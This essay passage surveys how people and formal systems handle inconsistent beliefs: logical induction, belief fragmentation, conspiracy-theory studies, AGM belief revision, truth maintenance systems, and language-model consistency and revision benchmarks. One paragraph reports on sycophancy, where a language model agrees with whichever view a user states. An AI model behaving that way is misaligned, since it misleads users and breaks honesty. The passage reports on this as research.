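Credences face the same difficulty, because probabilistic coherence requires certainty about every logical truth. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should surely have a credence of about 0.1. She needs more thinking, rather than new observations of the world, to settle the matter.

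Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner that improves such credences day by day. It sets a price for every claim in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable source publishes proofs, much like a community of mathematicians who add a few theorems to a public list each day.

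The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices, and it trades with simple computer programs called traders. Each day, a trader uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. One trader might compare the prices of a claim and its double negation, which means the same thing, then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. Another might buy shares in theorems that the reasoner has priced too low.

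A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. We calculate both by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader exploits the market, because it has never had more than $50 at risk and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

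The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. This is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. Suppose the reasoner prices both "the digit is even" and "the digit is not even" at 60 cents. A trader can sell it one share of each every day, taking in $1.20 and owing exactly $1, whatever the digit is. If the reasoner never corrects its prices, the trader's gains have no limit and the reasoner fails the criterion. If it corrects them after 30 days, the trader has made $6 and can make no more this way. The criterion allows that loss, but the rule against Dutch books doesn't allow even the 20 cents lost on the first day.

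Traders can profit from inconsistent prices even when no proof settles the claims they buy. Suppose the mathematicians prove that at least one of two claims is true, though neither can be proved by itself. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that must be worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when someone proved a claim would set a price on whether the claim could be proved. Logical induction values shares under whole assignments of true and false, so a claim that nobody can prove or disprove can still have a sensible price.

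It isn't obvious that any prices could satisfy the criterion, since they have to account for how traders react to them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a claim that its own price is below 50 cents. The claim is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, but false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The design therefore requires their orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell.

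Several good properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the price of every claim must eventually settle. These final prices are coherent, for similar reasons. Theorems end up at $1, and if two claims can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" ends up as the sum of their prices.

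The reasoner also learns patterns before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him many unproved results. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust later ones that he could not yet prove. Similarly, if a fast procedure generates only theorems, the reasoner's prices for them will eventually approach $1, even if each proof takes much longer to find than the last. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents.

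All of these guarantees concern the long run. The reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because nobody can make unlimited gains in a limited time. Coherence in the limit is an especially weak guarantee, since the reasoner could be completely certain of two incompatible claims until a calculation settled them. The criterion does rule out making that mistake forever with each new pair of the same kind, but it sets no useful deadline for stopping. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and call it "ultimately impractical".

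They also point out that the algorithm doesn't select which claims to consider. It processes more and more claims, and checks them against more and more traders, regardless of which claims matter. A person has to choose what to think about, and Lewis could have resolved his conflict in a moment, without a market or a truth table, if something had prompted him to think about the street and the railway together.

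### How separate storage hides a conflict

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis explains why he didn't notice that three of his beliefs were inconsistent: Nassau Street ran east–west, the railway ran north–south, and the two were parallel. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and different situations brought different fragments into use. One fragment contained the first and third beliefs, and another contained the second and third. Each fragment was consistent, and none contained all three beliefs, so he never used them all at once.

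Lewis's account also explains why he didn't believe everything, as standard logic would allow. To infer an arbitrary claim, he would have had to use the conflicting beliefs together as premises, and he did not combine premises from different fragments. Drawing a conclusion from a single belief is safe because it can't mix fragments, but an inference from two or more premises can, even if it only joins them with "and". When he brought the fragments together, he kept the belief that the street and railway were parallel and gave up the other two, concluding that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

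So fragmentation can be useful to a believer who makes mistakes. If Lewis had drawn every conclusion he could from all his beliefs together, one wrong belief about a street could have led to many other wrong beliefs. A person who keeps her beliefs apart limits the harm from each error, but loses the chance to discover it by comparing it with something else she knows.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that appealing to fragments explains nothing. We say that a person fails to act on a belief because the fragment containing it isn't active. But the only available account of an active fragment is that its beliefs are guiding what the person thinks and does, so the explanation just restates that she doesn't act on the belief. To predict her behaviour, we would have to know which circumstances bring which beliefs to mind, and then we would no longer need fragments.

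Norby thinks that research on memory already explains much of how people find or miss contradictions. How easily people retrieve a memory depends on how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it and what cues are around them. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it at once on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby also imagines a person who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could remind her of the first two beliefs without the third. She could then miss the contradiction even though her brain may well store all three in the same memory system.

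He also objects that too many other states count as beliefs if, as on this view, believing something only means acting as if it were true in some circumstances. Suppose someone at a party says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you play along to keep the conversation moving. For those few minutes you act as if the tooth were gold without believing it.

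Norby is probably right that "fragment" is a poor name for a part of the mind, but his own account of memory leads to much the same conclusion about contradictions. People compare beliefs only when they think of them together, and a cue that brings one belief to mind often doesn't bring up a conflicting one. We can test this, since a suitable cue should expose the conflict. Egan defends fragmented models but agrees that they leave much unsettled, including how to construct them and what would make a fragmented believer rational.

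### Contradictions in plain sight

People also miss contradictions when every claim is in front of them. In *Illusions in Reasoning About Consistency* (2000), Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi, Girotto and Legrenzi gave people sets of statements and asked whether all the statements in a set could be true together. People found the task harder when they had to consider more possibilities. They also made predictable mistakes, judging some inconsistent sets consistent and some consistent sets inconsistent.

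For example, suppose a friend tells you that exactly one of two statements about a café is true. The first is that it serves tea or coffee, or both. The second is that it serves coffee and cake. She then adds that the café does serve coffee and cake. Everything she has told you can't be true, because a café that serves coffee and cake also serves coffee, which makes both statements true, and she said that only one was. The contradiction is easy to miss because her last remark matches one of the two statements.

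Johnson-Laird and colleagues explain such errors by what people picture when they consider a statement. People picture what would be the case if it were true, and tend not to picture what would have to be false. In the café problem, they picture coffee and cake and forget that the statement about tea or coffee would then have to be false. Leaving out what would be false saves memory and usually does no harm. The researchers chose problems in which it causes errors, so their results don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary life. The results do show that people can miss a conflict between beliefs even when the beliefs are put side by side.

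A different experiment suggests that people can hold on to ideas they learned long ago were wrong. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked adults who had studied science for many years to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements had the same answer in science and in the naive theory children usually form first, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others used the same ideas but were true in one and false in the other, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Participants were slower and less accurate on the second type in all ten subjects tested, including astronomy, evolution, germs and fractions.

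Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that the naive theories survive alongside the scientific ones. Something does seem to have competed with the right answer, but it may have been an old habit of thought that people have to override each time. That explanation fits the results at least as well as a second, contradictory belief does. Hesitating before agreeing that the Earth goes around the sun doesn't mean that a person believes the sun goes around the Earth, since she wouldn't say so or plan anything on that basis if she had a moment to think.

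### Dead and alive

The best-known claim that people believe outright contradictions comes from research on conspiracy theories. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and alive*, asked 137 people about the death of Princess Diana. The more strongly participants believed she had faked her death, the more strongly they believed she had been murdered. In a second study, with 102 people, those who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid on his compound were also more likely to think he was still alive.

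Wood and colleagues suggested that a more general belief connects the contradictory ones. Parry's *Contradictions Don't Deter Conspiracy Theorists* reports that a belief that the Obama administration was hiding something statistically explained the link between the two bin Laden theories. Someone convinced of a cover-up may find any story attractive if it contradicts the official one. On this view, conspiracy beliefs that are inconsistent with one another still have considerable explanatory coherence, since each supports the idea of a deceitful government.

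But a positive correlation doesn't show that anyone believes both theories. Imagine 100 people who rate each Diana theory from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sixty of them answer 1 to both, and 30 are unsure and answer 3 to both. Five are certain that she was murdered and answer 5 and 1, while five are certain that she faked her death and answer 1 and 5. The correlation is about 0.41, though nobody agrees with both theories. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between people who firmly reject both and people who are unsure about both.

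van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether something like this lay behind the original finding. In four studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, they used 28 sets of contradictory theories and also asked participants whether they believed the official account. If conspiracy theorists really tend to believe contradictions, the correlation should appear among people who reject that account.

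| Group | Average correlation between contradictory theories |
|---|---|
| All participants | 0.40 |
| Those who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| Those who rejected it | −0.13 |
| Those who rejected it, on whether someone was dead or alive | −0.25 |

The original result held across all participants, but not among those who rejected the official account, the people it was supposed to describe. In that group, people who favoured one theory were on average slightly less likely to favour the other. In the first study, the gap between the average ratings of two theories was widest for Diana's death. The 224 people who doubted that she died in a car accident gave an average rating of 3.68 to the theory that the government killed her and 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death. The gap was much smaller on some other topics, such as Hitler's death, where it was about 0.5.

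Among people in the Dutch study who rejected the official view of climate change, ratings of the theory that it isn't happening had a correlation of 0.33 with ratings of the theory that it is happening without human causes. The average rating for the first theory was 2.94, just below the midpoint of the scale, so the group as a whole did not accept both. It is hard to tell from a rating scale whether someone holds contradictory beliefs or just finds each theory more plausible than the official one. The latter can be coherent, since a person could have a credence of 0.4 in each theory.

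Looking only at people who reject the official account is also a problem. People often reject it because they have accepted one particular alternative, so they don't need another. Selecting these participants could therefore produce a negative correlation even if a fair number of them believed both theories. It would be better to count the people who agree with both. Van Prooijen and colleagues found some, but only in low proportions. People can therefore hold contradictory beliefs about whether someone is alive, but the evidence gives no reason to think that conspiracy theorists do so regularly.

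### Why a model's answers may never meet

Lewis thought his account applied to data banks and encyclopedias as well as to people, because users consult them a little at a time. Language models are even more vulnerable to this kind of inconsistency. With the same weights, a model can answer "east–west" to one question about Nassau Street and "north–south" to another. It computes each answer from its weights and the context, and nothing in that process compares the new answer with its others. The two answers may therefore never be compared unless somebody puts both into the same context.

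Like people's answers, a language model's answers depend on the cues it is given. Pres and colleagues discuss sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers toward what the user seems to believe. A model may agree with a user who mentions that he thinks Nassau Street runs north–south, and also agree with a user who says the opposite. Each reply looks reasonable to the user who receives it, so only someone who sees both conversations can notice the contradiction.

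Pres and colleagues propose scoring such groups of answers together. One rule specifies a relation between two questions, and a second specifies how their answers should be related when the first applies. A pair of answers scores −1 if the questions meet the first rule but the answers break the second, and 0 otherwise. For example, the answers to two rewordings of one question should have the same meaning, and when two claims contradict each other, the model should call one true and the other false.

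The rule for contradictory claims works only for a claim and its exact negation. "Nassau Street runs east–west" and "Nassau Street runs north–south" can't both be true, but they can both be false, and on Lewis's corrected view they are. A model that rejected both would be right, but it would count as inconsistent under the rule. For pairs like this, the rule should penalize a model only for accepting both claims.

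Even with better rules, someone has to decide which questions to compare. Researchers so far have mostly compared answers to rewordings of the same question, where this choice is easy. Faghih and colleagues found that models' answers changed with the wording, but this doesn't show how often models contradict themselves on questions that differ in content, where a conflict might involve three or more answers.

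Once conflicting claims are in the same context, finding the conflict depends on careful reading. Li, Raheja and Kumar tested this in *ContraDoc* (2023), using documents with deliberate self-contradictions. Of the four models they tried, GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable when the contradiction was subtle or depended on context. The result is mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced all four. A model that reads well can still overlook a conflict in its own earlier text, or notice it and continue anyway. It also can't find a contradiction between an answer in its context and one it would have given in another conversation.

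## Choosing which belief to give up

When Lewis noticed that his three beliefs about Princeton conflicted, he gave up two and kept the third. Giving up one might have been enough, but he couldn't tell which from the contradiction alone. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, thought we face the same kind of choice with all our beliefs about the world, because we test them against experience together, not one at a time. A person can therefore keep believing any statement, whatever she observes, if she changes enough of her other beliefs. She can also revise any statement, even a law of logic. Philosophers call this picture the web of belief. Beliefs about what we see and hear are near the edge. Logic is near the centre, where a change would disturb so many other beliefs that people have good practical reasons to try something else first.

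Suppose a visitor believes that all swans in this park are white and that this bird is a swan in this park. It follows that the bird is white. Then the bird comes closer, and it looks black. She has at least four ways to remove the conflict:

- She can give up the rule, and accept that some swans in this park aren't white.
- She can give up the identification, and decide that the bird is a goose.
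- She can reject the observation, and blame the evening light.
- She can question something she took for granted, such as that a white bird can't also be black. A white swan covered in soot is white in one sense and black in another.

If she gives up the rule, she still has to decide whether to keep part of it. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates this with the example of a black swan from Sweden. The rule implied that all the *other* swans were white, and logic doesn't determine whether she should keep that weaker claim.

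### The AGM theory

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who had described the paradox of the preface twenty years earlier, published what is still the dominant formal theory of belief revision. People call it AGM after their initials. It deals with full beliefs and represents everything a reasoner believes as a set K with deductive closure. Since closure is an ideal, Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways in which K can change:

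- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent.

If the visitor merely expanded her beliefs with "this bird is black", she would believe a contradiction and therefore, by closure, every claim. She needs revision instead, and AGM sets out postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. Four of them are central here (¬p means "not p").

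| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K * p | She ends up believing the new claim. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | Her new beliefs don't conflict, unless the new claim contradicts itself. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | She gains no beliefs except those that follow from the new claim and her old beliefs. |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K * p | If the new claim doesn't conflict with her old beliefs, she keeps them all. |

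The Success postulate requires the visitor to accept the new information, so she can't reject it by blaming the light. The Consistency postulate requires her revised beliefs to be consistent, so she must give up the rule, the identification or something else she took for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, since a person might reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept from anyone.

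The other two postulates don't help her choose. Preservation applies only when the new claim is consistent with the old beliefs, and here it isn't. Inclusion requires the result to be contained in K + p, which here contains every claim, so any result satisfies it. A visitor who forgot everything except that the bird was black and what follows from that would satisfy all four postulates.

The theory's account of what she should keep comes from splitting revision into two steps, using a formula called the Levi identity:

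K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The visitor first stops believing that the bird isn't black, and then adds that it is. The first step is harder, because if she removes as little as possible, she ends up with an opinion on every question once she adds the new belief. When she believed that the bird wasn't black, she also believed, by closure, "either the bird isn't black or it will rain tomorrow" and "either the bird isn't black or it won't rain tomorrow". She can't keep both, since together they imply that the bird isn't black, but removing as little as possible means keeping one. When she then adds that the bird is black, she has to believe either that it will rain tomorrow or that it won't, and the same reasoning applies to every other question.

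She could instead keep only the beliefs that all of these largest possible sets share. But Gärdenfors reports that this leaves her with only the new claim and its consequences. AGM takes a middle course called partial meet contraction, in which she selects the best of the largest sets and keeps the beliefs that those share.

### What makes a belief hard to give up

To say which sets are best, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant a reasoner is to give up a belief compared with her other beliefs. If one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because she can't give up the second and keep the first. The conjunction "p and q" is only as entrenched as its less entrenched part, because she can give up the conjunction by giving up that part alone.

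Suppose the visitor's identification of the bird and her belief that all the other swans are white both have rank 3, and the full rule has rank 2. (The numbers only show the order.) If she had no other reason to think the bird wasn't black, that belief also has rank 2. She then gives up the rule, but keeps the identification and her belief about the other swans.

The exact test for keeping a belief q when giving up p is that "p or q" must be more entrenched than p alone:

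q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and p < (p ∨ q)

The test makes an exception for logical truths, which nobody can give up. A simpler test would keep q only when q is more entrenched than p, but it would discard weakly held beliefs that have nothing to do with p. If the visitor also believes, without much conviction, that the park café closes at five, she would lose that belief when she gives up "the bird isn't black". Under the official test, she keeps it provided that "either the bird isn't black or the café closes at five" is more entrenched than "the bird isn't black".

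None of this determines how she should rank the rule against the identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a reasoner should generally keep natural laws over single facts, because laws explain more. If a rule about one park's swans counts as a law, the visitor should decide that the bird isn't a swan. But if she has a clear view of its neck and beak, she would surely do better to give up the rule. AGM allows either ranking. It has the reasoner give up the least entrenched belief, but leaves her to decide which one that is. Gärdenfors thinks this is right, because he doesn't expect logic alone to determine a revision.

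### The dispute over recovery

The most debated postulate in the theory is Recovery, which concerns contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so someone who gives up a belief and then adds it back should regain everything she lost along with it. This seems right for a woman who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there.

But suppose a friend tells our visitor that there is a swan on the pond, and she later learns that he made it up. She stops believing that there is any bird on the pond. Then a warden tells her there is one. According to Recovery, she should again believe it is a swan, even though her only reason for thinking so was the friend's made-up story. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a reader learns that her book about Cleopatra's son and daughter is a novel, then hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child.

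A theory of contraction without Recovery has been hard to find. The simpler test for keeping beliefs avoids Recovery, but under that test, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under this test there is at least one she can't give up alone. The dispute matters less for revision, because Gärdenfors reports a proof that the two tests always produce the same beliefs once the new claim has been added.

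Recovery causes trouble because K doesn't record why the reasoner believes anything. Some theories therefore replace K with a belief base, a smaller set of basic beliefs from which she infers the rest. Recovery needn't hold for belief bases.

### A program that records its reasons

Computer scientists had already built programs that keep such records. In the late 1970s, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores the justification for each conclusion that a separate reasoning program draws. It labels each claim "in" if the claim currently has a valid justification and "out" if it doesn't. Some claims are assumptions, which stay "in" until the system finds a reason to withdraw them.

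For the swan example, the system might store the following, with one extra conclusion about how easy the bird will be to see.

| Claim | Justification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All swans in this park are white. | Assumption | in | out |
| This bird is a swan in this park. | Assumption | in | in |
| This bird is white. | The two claims above | in | out |
| This bird will be easy to see at dusk. | It is white | in | out |
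| This bird is black. | Observation | out | in |

When the reasoning program reports that the bird is black, it also reports that "white" and "black" contradict each other. The system traces the contradiction back through the justifications. "This bird is white" came from the rule and the identification, and the search ends there because both are assumptions. The system records that the two can't both be in while the bird is black, to avoid repeating the mistake, and withdraws one of them. If it withdraws the rule, "This bird is white" loses its only justification and goes out, and so does the claim about dusk. If the bird also wore a reflective tag, the claim about dusk would have a second justification and would stay in.

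The records also make the change easy to reverse. If the visitor discovers that the "black bird" was a shadow, the system withdraws the observation, no longer has a reason to exclude the rule, and restores the conclusions that depended on the rule. Unlike Recovery, this restores a belief only if its old justification is valid again. But the justifications only narrow the choice of what to withdraw to two assumptions, so a programmer has to supply a preference or let the program pick arbitrarily.

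Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so trying out a different repair means relabelling the claims. In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a version that keeps track of many sets of assumptions at once. It records the smallest sets of assumptions that would support each claim. In our example, "this bird is white" depends on the rule and the identification together. If the system also treats the observation as an assumption, it records that all three can't hold at once. It can still use any two: the rule and the identification, the rule and the observation, or the identification and the observation. It doesn't have to choose a pair, and can report what would be true under each. The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with every added assumption.

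### People tend to drop the rule

Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, tested which belief people give up when they have to accept a new fact. They gave 120 students a rule, a fact and the conclusion that followed, and then told them that the conclusion was false. Half the students saw problems made of letters and nonsense words, and the other half read science-fiction stories. One rule in the stories was that aliens called Pylons live in any ancient ruin that has a force field.

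| Choice when the conclusion proved false | Symbols | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and reject the fact | 25% | 14% |
| Reject the rule and keep the fact | 37% | 58% |
| Reject the rule and be unsure of the fact | 38% | 29% |

Most students rejected the rule, but students choosing at random would have done so 67% of the time, because two of the three options involved rejecting it. The rate in the symbol problems, 75%, is not far above that. The result for the stories is stronger, and the result of a later experiment with 35 students is stronger still. That experiment used everyday topics, such as a photography club's admission policy. In one type of problem, students had only two options, and they gave up the rule in 82% of their choices.

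The order of the information mattered too. Some students first learned that a ruin had no Pylons, concluded that it had no force field, and then learned that it did have one. The rule and the two conflicting facts were the same as in the other version, but only 29% of these students rejected just the rule, while 54% rejected it and also became unsure of the first fact. So people don't seem to choose which belief to give up by using a fixed ranking of rules and facts that applies whichever fact they learn last.

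People have little reason to believe a rule about Pylons, so it might be unusually easy to give up. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) instead used highly plausible rules, such as the rule that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. They asked 62 people to explain how the conflict could have arisen. Of the explanations they could classify, 83% implied a change to the rule and 17% implied that the fact was wrong. So people give up plausible rules too, at least when asked to explain a conflict.

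Both experiments left out one of the visitor's options, rejecting the new information. The researchers wanted participants to accept it, much as AGM's Success postulate requires. But Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that people often ignore, reject or reinterpret claims that conflict with what they believe. The experiments can therefore show which old belief people give up once they have accepted a new claim, but not how often they accept one.

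### Revising by explaining

AGM and many philosophers hold that a reasoner should change as little as possible. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency*, propose that people are usually trying to explain the conflict instead. When a fact they can't dispute conflicts with their beliefs, people first drop any belief that they already doubted or that directly contradicts the fact. If there is no such belief, they drop whichever one doesn't match the fact. For the visitor this is probably the rule, because it brings to mind a white swan. Then they use their knowledge of causes to work out what led to the conflict.

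These explanations often go further than consistency requires. *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes an earlier study in which people read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten and survived. They more often invented a cause, such as an antidote or thick clothing that kept the venom out, than said simply that viper bites aren't always deadly. They also preferred the invented causes when they could compare the options. Having an explanation also seems to make revision easier, since people who already had one in mind were quicker to change their beliefs.

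Adding an invented cause to a story can make it less probable. "Soot fell on the park and blackened the bird" can't be more probable than "soot fell on the park", because the first claim includes the second. But when Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) asked people to rate explanations of inconsistencies, the participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. These ratings violate the axioms of probability, so a search for explanatory coherence can produce probabilistically incoherent credences.

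It is less clear that people make more changes than they need to. Vasileiou and colleagues count giving up a rule as "non-minimal" because a rule contains more information than a single fact, but they acknowledge that under classical theories giving up a rule is as good as giving up a fact. In their third experiment, which is a better test, they replaced each rule with several separate statements about particular cases and asked 60 people what they would keep, discard or alter. People made an average of 2.14 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two were enough.

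But the researchers had also given these people an explanation that cast doubt on the rule in general. If the visitor learns that a nearby chimney has been covering the park's swans in soot, she has reason to doubt that any of them looks white. She would be changing many beliefs, but perhaps no more than the news requires. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people remove one conflict and stop, but people may still be making the smallest change that fits everything they have learned.

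### An explanation can hide the conflict

In five studies reported in *Hidden conflicts*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found that explaining an inconsistency made people worse at recognizing it later. This didn't happen to people who had judged which of the events was more surprising, so thinking about the statements wasn't the cause. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird conclude that explaining leads people to treat a rule as something that usually holds. Once the visitor has thought of soot, she reads "all swans in this park are white" as "swans in this park are normally white", and a black one no longer contradicts it.

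Her new belief is consistent with a black swan, so in one sense she hasn't missed anything. But she has changed the rule without noticing, and may go on stating it in its old form. She may also have no evidence for the soot. According to *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of work by the same research group, people may overlook an inconsistency whenever a plausible explanation is available, whether or not it is true. A wrong explanation could therefore leave her with a false belief and remove the conflict that might have led her to correct it.

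### How language models revise in a conversation

In 2024 Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Belief Revision*, gave similar problems to about 30 language models, using a dataset called Belief-R. A model reads premises that support a conclusion, then another premise that may or may not undermine it. The models generally struggled to revise when they should have, and those that were good at revising often did worse when the old conclusion still held. A test of revision has to include both kinds of problem, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always changing its answer or never changing it. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, but the trade-off is still worth remembering when reading such scores.

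Small models still make both mistakes. *DeltaLogic* (2026) slightly changed the premises of standard logic problems after the model had answered. Some models kept their old answers, and others switched to saying that the answer was uncertain. The better ones mostly revised correctly but sometimes declined to answer or changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) turned the AGM postulates into 2,400 artificial scenarios and tested seven larger models. All of them usually accepted the new claim (Success) and ended up with consistent answers (Consistency). But they also lost unrelated beliefs, as if the visitor who saw the black swan had also stopped believing that the café closes at five. When the scenarios required several revisions in a row, the models also kept using withdrawn claims. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better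 at single revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

*AGM-Bench* reports the lost beliefs as violations of Inclusion and Preservation, which it describes as minimal change and the stability of unrelated beliefs. These are stricter than the AGM postulates of the same names, which require almost nothing once the new claim contradicts the old beliefs. The benchmark also counts a loss as a mistake if the new evidence didn't logically affect the belief. By that standard, a person who thought of soot and began to doubt the colour of the other swans would also be making a mistake. A logical test can't distinguish a careless loss from a sensible one, although most of the models' losses are probably errors, since there may be little to explain in artificial scenarios.

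### What these tests leave out

In all these tests the premises are in the model's context. A model that reads "all swans in this park are white" has no belief about that park in its weights, and only has to work out what follows from the text. Elio and Pelletier noted a similar limit in their own experiments, since a student told to accept a sentence about Pylons doesn't necessarily believe it. A model may continue to use a withdrawn claim simply because the sentence is still in its context, where it can affect every later answer. That would be a failure to keep track of a text rather than reluctance to give up a belief.

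Good results are limited in the same way, because a revision made in context is lost when the conversation ends. The tests also don't show which of a model's long-standing beliefs are most entrenched. A program like Doyle's couldn't trace those beliefs back to their justifications, because the weights contain no list of claims with justifications beside them. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), which examines attempts to change particular facts in a model's weights, questions whether language models have coherent, revisable beliefs at all. To find out which belief a model would give up, researchers would have to train it to accept that the bird is black and then ask it about the rule and the identification in separate conversations.

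## How far a change spreads to other beliefs

A visitor who gives up her rule about the swans in a park should also give up any belief she held only because of it, such as that the next swan she sees there will be white. Researchers test whether reasoners do this by changing one belief, with an argument, a correction or further training, and then measuring others that ought to change with it. Those other beliefs must follow from the first, because otherwise someone who keeps them has made no mistake.

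### Opinions that move one at a time

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished static constraint, where knowing one of a person's political opinions helps to predict the others, from dynamic constraint, where changing one opinion makes the others change too. Opinions can be linked in the first way only. For example, a voter might take her views on both taxes and railways from her party, so that knowing one helps to predict the other, but an argument that changes her mind about railways need not affect what she thinks about taxes.

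Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, looked for dynamic constraint using newspaper opinion pieces. Each participant read one of four articles or none. The articles took libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and bank regulation, and all criticized government waste or interference. Participants then answered four questions on each topic, so the researchers could compare an article's effect on its own topic with its effect on the other three. They ran the experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, participants recruited through the survey company Lucid, and an "elite" group of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance.

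| Sample | People | Average correlation between topics | Effect on the article's own topic | Effect on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The articles clearly changed opinions on their own topics, and some of the change lasted at least a month. Opinions on other topics hardly changed. Nine of those 144 effects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* puts the average spillover across the three samples at −1.7% of the direct effect, correcting the original paper's figure of 1.4%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is −8% to 6%.

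But perhaps we shouldn't expect much spillover here. Someone can decide that the government wastes money on railways and still want it to regulate banks without being inconsistent. Even if the whole correlation between two topics came from one opinion causing the other, a change in the first would change the second by roughly the correlation times the original change. For the elite group that would be 22% of the direct effect, which is within the group's confidence interval of about −26% to 26%. For the Mechanical Turk workers it would be 6%, which is also within their interval. The experiment therefore rules out large spillovers, but not spillovers as weak as the correlations between the opinions.

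Two further experiments used topics with closer links. In one, some people rated the statement that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, while others rated a version about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The extra words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954. Answers to four later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer barely changed. The only significant difference was in the replication, where support for excusing officials who object to same-sex marriage from issuing licences fell by about 4 percentage points, though it should have risen if the change had spread. However, the extra words may not have changed anyone's beliefs, because they also changed the question. Someone who would allow only religious employers to refuse could answer the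 two versions differently without changing her mind. The experiment may therefore be weaker evidence against dynamic constraint than the fairly strong correlations between answers to all these questions suggest.

The other experiment, which repeated earlier work by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, did change a belief. People saw a graph of American income inequality whose vertical scale made the recent rise look either small or dramatic. The share who believed inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher with the dramatic version in the original study and 23 points higher in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, and neither fall was statistically significant. The original estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a modest effect is still possible. Also, rising inequality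 is a reason to think the economy is unfair only if you think the richest people don't deserve their gains.
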